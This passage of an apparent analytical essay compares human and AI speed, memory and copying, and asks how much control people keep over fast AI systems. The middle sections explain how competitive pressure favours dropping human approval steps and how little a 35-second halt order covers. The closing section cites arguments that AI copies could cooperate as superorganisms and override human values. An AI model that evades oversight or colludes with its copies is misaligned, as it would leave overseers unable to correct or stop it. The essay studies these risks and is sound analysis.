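Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people mainly take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes reached about 5. Rates are higher for reading, at 28 to 45, and for recognising objects, at 30 to 50. *Vision* (2025) cites observations from the 1950s that people recognise about 40 bits of visual information a second. The estimate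 of "about 10" bits per second is best read as somewhere between 5 and 50.

The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, the implant maker, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, recorded ten times a second. But this calculation counts each recorded position as a new choice, even though a knee's position largely determines where it will be a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister avoid the same mistake with typing by not counting all the keys on the keyboard.

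Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is less sure, because all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in the measurements. Whether it exists is still an open question, which matters a great deal for brain implants. It matters less for someone supervising a machine today, who has to read, judge and answer consciously, at the low rate that Sauerbrei, like Zheng and Meister, accepts.

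By the measure used for the typist, a model writing 60 tokens a second produces about 225 bits per second, and GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed produces about 2,800. An expert typing for eight hours without a break would produce 57,600 words, and Sol at full speed could write that many in 102 seconds. Zheng and Meister expected that once the last human driver retires, engineers would rebuild roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second. They wrote that people should then stay off those roads, as snails should stay off highways.

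A person limited to ten bits per second can still direct a very fast machine. Zheng and Meister describe a paralysed person who steers a robotic exoskeleton by voice. If the machine predicts what its user is likely to want, it can bring a drink to the user's lips after two or three words. This is a good argument for the symmetry claim as far as results go, because a slow person can start any amount of fast work. But the machine has to decide whatever the words leave out, so the more it does per word, the more of the decisions it makes, and tool access gradually becomes delegated access.

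### What a person's approval costs

Amdahl's law, which earlier described copies working in parallel, also covers a machine that waits for a person. If a share p of a task runs s times faster and the rest runs as before, the whole task runs

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a job of 100 hours, of which a person spends five approving steps. A machine does the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster, in 57 minutes. The job now takes five hours and 57 minutes, so it runs about 17 times faster. A machine of unlimited speed would still leave the five hours, and the job could never run more than 20 times faster.

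If the machine also handles the approvals at the same speed, the job takes one hour. The table shows the gain from removing the person at three machine speeds.

| Machine's speed-up | Whole job, person approving | Share of time spent on approval | Whole job, machine approving | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34% | 10 times | 1.45 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 84% | 100 times | 5.95 times |
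| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 98% | 1,000 times | 51 times |

The person works equally hard in every row. With a slow machine, keeping the person adds less than 50% to the time each job takes, which many firms would accept to make fewer mistakes. With the fastest machine, a rival that drops the approvals finishes 51 jobs in the time a firm that keeps them needs for one. So the case for removing the person gets stronger as the machine gets faster, even if the person's judgment is as good as ever.

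The same law applies when no people are involved. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on professional tasks such as legal and engineering documents. The fast version can write up to fourteen times faster, but it finished these tasks only 5.6 times faster. If it wrote fourteen times faster throughout, about 12% of the original time went on things that faster writing doesn't speed up, presumably including running tools. On hard exam questions, where the model does little except think, it was 6.9 times faster.

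Buyers are already paying to reduce delays. Chip customers favoured total throughput for years, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please*, but AI companies now sell faster service from the same model as a separate product, and demand for it is strong. OpenAI's announcement presents speed as "a competitive advantage" and describes how the company's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With the fast model, they can do this several times in a working day. The machine used to work while people slept, so their absence caused no delay, but now each round ends with a person having to read the results and choose what to try next.

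OpenAI says its engineers keep responsibility for judgment and deployment when they use the fast model to deal with system failures. Firms can keep people in that position and still save time by asking for their approval less often. If the person in the example approves only one step in ten, the time they spend falls from five hours to half an hour and the job runs about 67 times faster. The person then sees only a tenth of what happens, and can control the rest only by deciding beforehand what the machine may do.

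### What happened in the markets

For years, people in financial markets have used programs that buy and sell in fractions of a second, faster than any person could. These people choose the strategy and keep the profits, and on ordinary days they get what they want from the programs' speed.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs that day's crash in US markets. At 2:32 in the afternoon, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves.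 Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, under a rule the exchange had set in advance. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% above or below the shares' value moments earlier, including some at a cent and some at $100,000. People helped repair the damage that evening, when the exchanges cancelled those trades.

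The fund company had earlier sold the same number of contracts partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. That sale took more than five hours. In 2010 the program finished in about twenty minutes, which was the speed the company had asked for but left it no time to reconsider.

Two years later the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software without a working limit. In about 45 minutes the software made some four million unwanted trades and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight owned the machines, employed the engineers and wanted the trading to stop, but by the time its staff found the fault, the firm was close to ruin.

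US regulators responded to the 2010 crash with limits on how far an individual share's price may move before trading pauses. These have helped, but whoever sets a limit has to guess what trouble will look like. On 24 August 2015 the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder for traders to work out what some investment funds were worth.

Developers of AI have started to build similar brakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is quick for a large organisation, and far better than having to find the right machine to switch off. But in 35 seconds, a model running at 750 tokens a second can write about 26,000 tokens, or 65 pages of text and commands. The high-frequency firms traded their 27,000 contracts in less than half that time. The 35 seconds also start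 only when someone gives the order, after a person or a monitoring program has noticed a problem.

A slower machine gives people more time to notice problems. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, a paper on how to keep digital archives safe, recommends running systems slowly, which it calls sloth, on the grounds that fast systems tend to fail fast, especially under attack. One archive network limits how quickly it checks and repairs its copies, so that an attacker can't alter many of them in a short time. Organisers of matches between people and programs in the video game StarCraft limit the programs to a rate of actions that a human can sustain, as Zheng and Meister mention. Archives can run slowly because hardly anyone is in a hurry for their contents, and a tournament can make every player obey the same rule. But a bank or an army that slowed its own machines would have to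 trust its rivals to do the same.

### Where thinking is not the slow part

Physics sets some limits on fast minds. Signals in the brain travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. Bostrom calculated that an electronic mind could therefore be as large as a dwarf planet and still send a signal between any two of its parts and back within a hundredth of a second. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would have to be much smaller to be equally well connected. Each round trip could take only a millionth of a second, in which light travels 300 metres, so no two parts could be more than 150 metres apart. To such a mind, a message from London to Sydney would seem to take more than nine minutes each way. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, adds that heat, the movement of data and the properties of materials will probably keep real computers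 well below the theoretical limits.

The world outside the computer is a much tighter limit at present. Nintil imagines a data centre running a brilliant AI in the middle of the Amazon jungle, where the AI could do nothing of interest. The same AI would be dangerous in a society where customers can rent compute almost anonymously and people often deal with one another through screens. Even there, it would have to wait for concrete to harden and for courts to give notice of hearings. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with one year of thinking and nine of laboratory work and patient trials. By Amdahl's law, an AI that thought infinitely fast would shorten the project to nine years, a speed-up of 1.11 times.

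In work like this, human approval adds little delay. A panel that spent a week on each of ten decisions would add ten weeks to the nine years, about 2%, so a company would gain almost nothing by abolishing it. The pressure to remove people is strongest where thinking is most of the work and the results take effect at once, as in trading, writing software, and attacking or defending computer networks. A lead in speed also turns into a lead in influence most quickly in these fields.

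The slow parts of the world may become faster. Better planning can replace ten experiments with two, and a laboratory can run several at once. A fast mind can also use the time it spends waiting. Nintil's essay describes a hypothetical AI that can do anything a person can do with their mind, but 100 times faster. Between weekly meetings, it would have the equivalent of nearly two years to prepare. A person at the meeting could have their own AI prepare for just as long, but in an hour they could read only about 14,000 words of its work.

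## How much of a machine's memory a person can use

Someone who has just read 14,000 words can hold a handful of points in mind at once, will remember some of the rest for years, and can look up everything else in the text. People call all three "memory". Computers have a counterpart to each, but people can use some of these counterparts much more than others.

### What people and models can hold

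How much a person can keep in mind at once depends on the material and how well they know it. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* compares the psychologist George Miller's estimate of seven items with Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four chunks, a chunk being any group that the person already knows as a unit. For example, the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 make four chunks. People can repeat about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, recall falls to about three chunks when experimenters stop people from rehearsing silently, and a well-learned pair of words takes up no more room than a single word. An expert can therefore hold far more information than a beginner in the same number of chunks.

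The closest equivalent in a language model is the context window. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of a million tokens for that model, which topped the firm's index in November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's rival model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Some models have larger windows. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists two million tokens for xAI's Grok 4.20. It also lists a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, so the strongest models' windows have grown little in almost three years.

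Comparing a model's million-token context window with the four chunks a person can hold in working memory exaggerates the difference. Someone halfway through a novel knows who the characters are without keeping them all in working memory, because long-term memory has stored them. A model doesn't add what it reads to its long-term memory, so its context window has to serve as both working memory and long-term memory for the text.

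Estimates of how much a person stores over a lifetime differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. The passage from Bostrom that AI Impacts reproduces cites about one billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is much less than a cheap phone holds. This estimate comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who calculated from memory experiments in 1986 that people retain roughly two bits for each second of study. High estimates are based on the connections between neurons. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that these connections came in about 26 distinguishable sizes in a rat's brain, enough to store 4.7 bits each. If the human brain has 100 trillion such connections, it could hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. The estimates differ so much because Landauer's covers what people can show they remember, while Bartol's covers what the brain could physically record. Much of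 that capacity presumably goes to skills, habits and perception, which memory tests don't measure.

A model's long-term memory is its weights. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that small models can hold about two bits of retrievable fact per weight. If that held for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights, it could store two trillion bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person. This is the fairer comparison because both figures cover only information that can be retrieved. It also fits everyday experience, since no one person could answer questions on Portuguese tax law, organic chemistry and the plots of Victorian novels as a leading model does.

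Models can also store material in files outside the context window and read parts of it back as needed. How much they can store depends only on how many disks someone buys, and a person can open the same files.

### How well models use a full window

A model that accepts a million tokens may still overlook some of them. Finding a single fact is the easiest test, and the best models now pass it almost every time. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), one Gemini 3 model made no mistakes on texts of up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens), and GPT-5 was right 94% of the time at that length. Its accuracy fell to 81% when it had to combine several passages.

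Longer texts and harder questions cause bigger losses. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the models' overall scores by 24% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost least, at 8.5%. Part of the average loss reflects models with smaller windows, because the testers had to cut out the middle of the text to make it fit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has room for a million tokens, fell from 85 to 50 on a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation. *CorpusQA* (2026), whose questions draw on an entire collection of documents, found a similar fall for an older Gemini model, from 80 to 51. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on texts of about 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed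 when the researchers made the task harder without lengthening the text.

The newest results are much better. In June 2026 Anthropic published scores on GraphWalks, a test that fills the context window with a list of one-way links between points with meaningless names. The model has to name every point that links directly to a given point, or every point exactly a set number of steps away from it. A score of 100 means the model named all the right points and no others.

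| Model | Direct links, 256,000 tokens | Direct links, 1 million | Several steps, 256,000 tokens | Several steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

No person could do this test from memory at any of these lengths. But a careful clerk with the list on paper and unlimited time would get everything right. Mythos 5 still makes errors when it has to follow several links in a row through a million tokens.

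Models also sometimes invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about people and things that the documents never mention. As the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median of 26 models lost 10.4 percentage points in overall accuracy, and most models made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers 3% of the time at the shorter length and 12% at the longer. The worst results came from older models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, so they probably overstate the risk for someone using a leading model today.

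### A million words of letters

People already share one advantage of a machine's memory, the ability to look things up. Writing let people keep more than anyone could remember, and library catalogues and search engines made it quicker to find the right page. Once a fact is in a file, a person can find it about as easily as an AI system can, provided they know what to look for.

Suppose an investigator obtains a construction company's letters, which total a million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours, or more than eight working days, and by the last day the investigator will have forgotten details from the first. The letters come to about 1.33 million tokens. Grok 4.20 could read them all at once, while Claude Fable 5.2 would have to read them in two parts. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, this would cost about $11.

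The investigator can also search the letters, and a search for a street name brings up every mention at once. But if the company paid bribes and its managers called them "consulting fees", a search for "bribe" finds nothing. The evidence is that on six occasions an invoice from the same consultant arrived three days before the city granted a permit. The invoices and the permits are in different folders, and no single letter looks suspicious. The investigator would already have to suspect the consultant to find this pattern by searching.

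Someone with all the letters in mind might simply notice it. At 300 words a page, the archive has 3,333 pages and more than five and a half million pairs of pages, far too many for a human reader to compare. A model with the whole archive in its context window can relate any page to any other. The test results above suggest that it would often find such a pattern and sometimes miss it.

Say the investigator asks the model for suspicious payments and it points to 40 pages. Those contain 12,000 words, which take 48 minutes to read, and the investigator can then judge whether they support an accusation. Reading them gives no hint of what the model left out. To check for that, the investigator could read 300 other pages chosen at random, which takes six hours. If the model missed k relevant pages, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about

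1 − (1 − 300/3,333)^k

The chance is 61% if the model missed ten pages and 9% if it missed only one. Giving the same letters to another company's model would be cheaper and would probably catch more, unless both models tend to overlook the same things.

The investigator therefore has tool access to what the model reports but only delegated access to the other 3,293 pages, which the model filtered out as irrelevant. In a trial, one of those pages could contain the evidence that would have cleared the accused.

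### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would object that this draws the line between the person and the archive in the wrong place. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that outside records can be part of someone's mind. In their example, recounted in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, finds the address in the notebook where he writes whatever he learns, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what Inga's neurons do for her. As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains, they held that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook, just as Inga believes it before she thinks about where the museum is.

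The example rests on what they called the parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* quotes in full. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside. "Cognitive processes ain't (all) in the head," they wrote. On this view, the symmetry claim looks much stronger for memory than for speed, because people could add to their own memories by buying a disk.

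According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, defenders of embedded cognition accept that people think with the help of their surroundings but deny that the surroundings become part of the mind. A cook may depend on a well-arranged kitchen, but the kitchen is not part of the cook. Otto and Inga also differ in practice. If the museum moves and Inga hears about it, she may immediately realize that her favourite café is no longer on the way. Otto can correct the address in his notebook and still have his old plan to stop at the café written on another page.

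Someone can accept the argument for Otto without accepting it for the construction company's letters. *Enacting Media* lists reliability, trustworthiness and easy access as conditions for an outside record to count, and a good AI system might meet them all. But Otto also wrote his entries himself and accepted each one at the time. Clark and Chalmers listed this as a feature of his case, though they weren't sure it was essential. It seems essential here, because the investigator has never seen most of the letters and has no opinion about them. It would be odd to say that the investigator already believes what they contain.

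Clark later emphasized tools that complement the brain by doing what it does badly. This describes AI better than the comparison with Otto does, but it supports the symmetry claim less, because the person and the model together may then know something that the person alone does not. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places generative AI somewhere between a work that someone directs from within and a process that extends the mind, and calls the result "midtended". For example, someone who accepts a model's suggested ending to a sentence has neither fully intended the words nor merely looked them up.

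Who can take the memory away or change it matters more for the balance of power than where the mind ends. New Scientist reports that Clark regards extending the mind as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who rely on generative AI will be helpless if a power cut or a cyberattack makes it unavailable. Suppliers can also cut off access to an AI, whereas someone would have to take Otto's notebook from his pocket to deprive him of it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to it for a time before restoring it.

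Changes can be harder to notice than losses. In a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment, also described in New Scientist, volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped an extra word into the saved list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. The list was short and they had typed it themselves, so an investigator who had never read the letters would have even less chance of spotting a forged one.

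### What people remember when AI does the work

A person who uses AI to recall things might still learn some of them. That seems to depend on how much of the work they leave to the AI. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. By the third session, when participants knew what to expect, six of the ChatGPT users still failed. The groups were small, but the search engine users seem to have remembered more because they still had to read the pages they found and write the sentences themselves.

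Using an AI assistant can also reduce how much a person understands. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who let the assistant write their code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more.

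Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the same split in a much larger experiment, in which they gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics exercises. With an ordinary chatbot, students' marks on the exercises rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of solutions. Their marks rose by 127%, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

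None of these experiments lasted more than a few months, so they can't show what ten years of daily use would do. In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) draw on more than 500 studies but still call the evidence on generative AI "initial". Their review covers only risks and harms, so it offers little evidence of how often the technology helps.

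People may gain more than they lose by forgetting facts that are easy to look up. Drivers who no longer memorise routes have lost little as long as their phones work. The loss is greater when people need the knowledge to judge the machine's answers. PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* describes laboratory puzzles in which people with a chatbot often gave wrong answers because it had confidently recommended them. Many did so even when the researchers paid for correct answers. People who were good at unfamiliar problems, or who enjoyed hard thinking, were better at rejecting bad advice. Similarly, an investigator who knows the building trade would wonder why a small firm needed a consultant so often, but one who had always relied on the model for that knowledge might not.

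### Learning that lasts

People are still better than AI at learning from a few examples and remembering what they learned. A new employee who hears once that a client hates phone calls will remember it for years. A leading model's weights stay fixed while people use it. TrustList lists GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, six months before its release, and notes that customers can't train it further on their own examples. Other models can be trained further, but this usually takes many examples and can damage what the model learned earlier.

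A model also needs far more words than a person to build up its knowledge. A child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to a common estimate. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many words. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the child also learns by seeing, touching and trying things, but that probably doesn't account for all of such a large difference.

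Models learn quickly from examples inside the context window. In one test used by Huang and colleagues, a model sees many labelled examples and has to label a new case. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 on it even when the range extended to a million tokens. But once the examples are no longer in the window, the model loses what it learned from them. It is then in much the same position as Otto, and developers have given it the same remedy, written notes. When Anthropic let Claude Fable 5 keep notes in files while it played the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved its play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable also reached the last part of the game three times more often. These results come from a single game, and Anthropic's announcement gives ratios without the underlying scores, but they suggest that newer models are getting much better at using notes.

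Notes work well for facts and rules. "This client prefers e-mail" fits on one line, and a developer can give that line to every other copy of the model at once. Notes work less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. A model also has to recognise what is worth writing down and later think to look for it, which is the same difficulty the investigator has with the search engine.

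So far, this leaves people with an advantage in jobs where they spend many years learning about the same place, colleagues and customers. They keep it only if they go on doing the work they learn from. A junior lawyer who drafts two hundred contracts remembers which clauses led to disputes, but she may remember very little about the contracts if an AI agent drafts them and she only signs them off.

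## Copying, and what people gain from copies they direct

The lawyer who learned from two hundred contracts can't pass on what she knows in an afternoon. If her firm wants a second lawyer as good, it has to hire someone and wait several years. An AI model with the same skill is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, so at half a byte per weight it takes up about 500 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can transfer that in 40 seconds, and loading it onto the chips takes a few more minutes.

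An operator can often copy a model without moving the file that contains its weights, because chips that already hold the weights can run many sessions side by side. Each session has its own context window and counts as a copy. Two copies therefore have the same weights and differ only in what they have read since they started.

People have nothing comparable to AI copying. Suppose a surgeon trains two successors over six years, and all three then do the same. After 18 years there are 27 surgeons, which is excellent growth for a hospital but very slow compared with copying software. The 27 will also have different habits, expect salaries and be free to leave. Only whole brain emulation could produce true copies of a person, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

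Tool access doesn't give people the advantage of copying, because someone who makes every decision for a hundred copies still makes one decision at a time, while the other 99 copies wait. Extra copies are useful only as far as they decide things for themselves, so people can have this advantage only through delegated access. Copying is therefore the hardest of the four cases for the symmetry claim, since with speed and memory people get at least part of the benefit while still making the decisions.

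A defender of the claim could answer that employers have always delegated decisions. The owner of a supermarket chain can't be in a thousand shops, so she hires managers to decide on her behalf. On this view, copies would be cheap staff whom anyone could hire. The comparison is good, but it gets weaker as the staff become more numerous and more alike.

### How many copies there could be

The number of copies that can run at once is

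N = C / c

where C is the compute available for running models and c is the compute that one copy needs.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used this kind of division to argue that AI would not have to be cleverer than people to overpower them. He assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take about 10^30 operations, and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. *Counting AGIs* collects other early forecasts, which, like Karnofsky's, were about models that nobody had built. The researcher Tom Davidson expected developers to be able to run 30 million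 copies of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once human-level AI existed.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, put OpenAI's output in 2025 at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI converted this into human workers using two estimates of how many tokens equal a person's eight-hour working day. The first is based on people thinking at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens a day, which gives 80 million workers. The second is based on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, which used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A working day is then 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from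 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

An older method divides the hardware's capacity by the 10^15 operations a second that a human brain may perform. It gives about 100,000 workers, roughly one-seventieth of Epoch AI's central figure. Both methods start from the same company's chips, and their results differ almost entirely because of the value guessed for c.

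A year later Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, looked at all companies together. They used the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of sessions per chip and got 33 to 171 million copies of a top model running at once, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A copy that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so Li and Bye equate these copies with 140 to 700 million full-time workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Some of the chips are still to come, and slow data centre construction could delay them.

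These figures don't account for how fast each copy works. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projected that one leading company would be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, which would amount to the thinking of 50 million people.

| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | The compute that trains the first human-level AI | 300 million copies for a year each |
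| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | The work of 7 million people |
| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | 6% of one leading company's compute | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 33–171 million copies of a top model, or 1.9 billion of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient one |

The number of AI copies that can run at once is growing faster than compute, and much faster than the human population, which grows by less than 1% a year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute now runs almost 1.8 times as many copies as a year earlier.

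However, a copy cannot yet match an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its staff (*Our latest work*). Li and Bye also warn that demand may not keep up, leaving many agents with too little to do. The estimates are best read as a supply of working hours, whose value will range from very little to a great deal depending on the job.

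### Ten years of work in 21 hours

One of the clearest examples of what people can gain from those hours comes from biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of DNA data in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They found an enzyme system associated with a row of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the finding's originality is in dispute.

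The search took 950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to put in as many, and few laboratories would ask a scientist to spend a decade going through sequences. An agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's, since an agent reads much faster than a biologist but may spend an hour on something a biologist would dismiss at a glance. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the agents went through more than 200,000 sequences, which is about ten per agent-hour, or six minutes each.

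The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) adds that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. If a scientist spent an hour on each candidate, 3,500 would take 21 months and 20 would take half a week. People could therefore judge the final 20 themselves, but they relied on the agents to rule out the other 3,480, much as the investigator relied on the model to choose which letters to leave out. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats just by looking at the DNA. Researchers then tested the system in a laboratory, but they still don't know what it does in nature.

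Copies are well suited to a search like this because each agent can read its own sequences without waiting for the others, one success is enough, and a laboratory test can show whether a discovery is real.

Anthropic says its scientists gave only "high-level direction". They got the enzyme system, but nobody gained the ten years of experience. Ten biologists spending a year on the same search might have found less, but they would have finished it knowing the material well enough to notice the next anomaly.

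### Skills, lessons and aims in common

A group of copies also differs in kind from a human workforce. In a January 2025 essay, Patel complained that people who expect human-level AI picture a very smart assistant and overlook what such assistants could do collectively. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes the essay's opening, where Patel points out that AI systems can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed".

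The essay, which Patel later turned into the film *What will automated firms look like?*, describes a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Human firms employ average engineers because excellent ones are scarce. An automated firm could copy its best engineer a million times, including the engineer's judgment and unwritten knowledge, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. It could also afford far more training. If it spent a billion dollars teaching a model one trade and then ran a million copies, the training would cost $1,000 per worker.

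Patel's firm also copies its chief executive. The head of a large company today learns about most of it from summaries that several layers of managers have shortened and made to sound better. A copied chief executive could attend every meeting, read every contract and then combine what all the copies had learned. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, people form the first fully automated corporations in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. In the following years, many companies keep a human board and some human workers but have almost no human managers. The members of such a board would gain delegated access to an entire company. They could still set its aims and replace its management, but everything they knew about it might come from copies of one model.

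Copies can pool what they learn because they have the same design. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, learned chess by having copies of one network play each other 44 million times in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The results of the copies' games went into training the same network, and the copies then played on with the improved version.

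Copies could also share what they learn in ordinary work. A doctor who sees 4,000 patients a year will meet a disease that affects one patient in 100,000 about once every 25 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI doctor, each with as many patients, would see 400 cases a year, and all of them could learn from each case. Epoch AI suggests that such sharing could let AI systems pick up missing skills very quickly. Language models don't yet learn from each other's work by themselves. A developer has to collect the records and train the model again, and the large AI companies promise business customers not to train on their data by default. Written notes are quicker to share. New copies can also start with the same weights and context, which spares them the years of schooling and induction that people need, as Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could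 delay a technological singularity*.

Copies might also share aims. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulated people who make copies of themselves, which then go separate ways and deal with one another. He argued that competition would favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, and he called such groups superorganisms. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared these groups to the social insects. Biologists have a rule for when self-sacrifice spreads among relatives:

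relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one for identical copies. Bee-like loyalty, which makes sense only among close kin, would therefore make sense among any number of copies. Shulman thought superorganisms might be more likely to override human values, but also that their members' ability to cooperate could help solve problems that nations fail to agree on.

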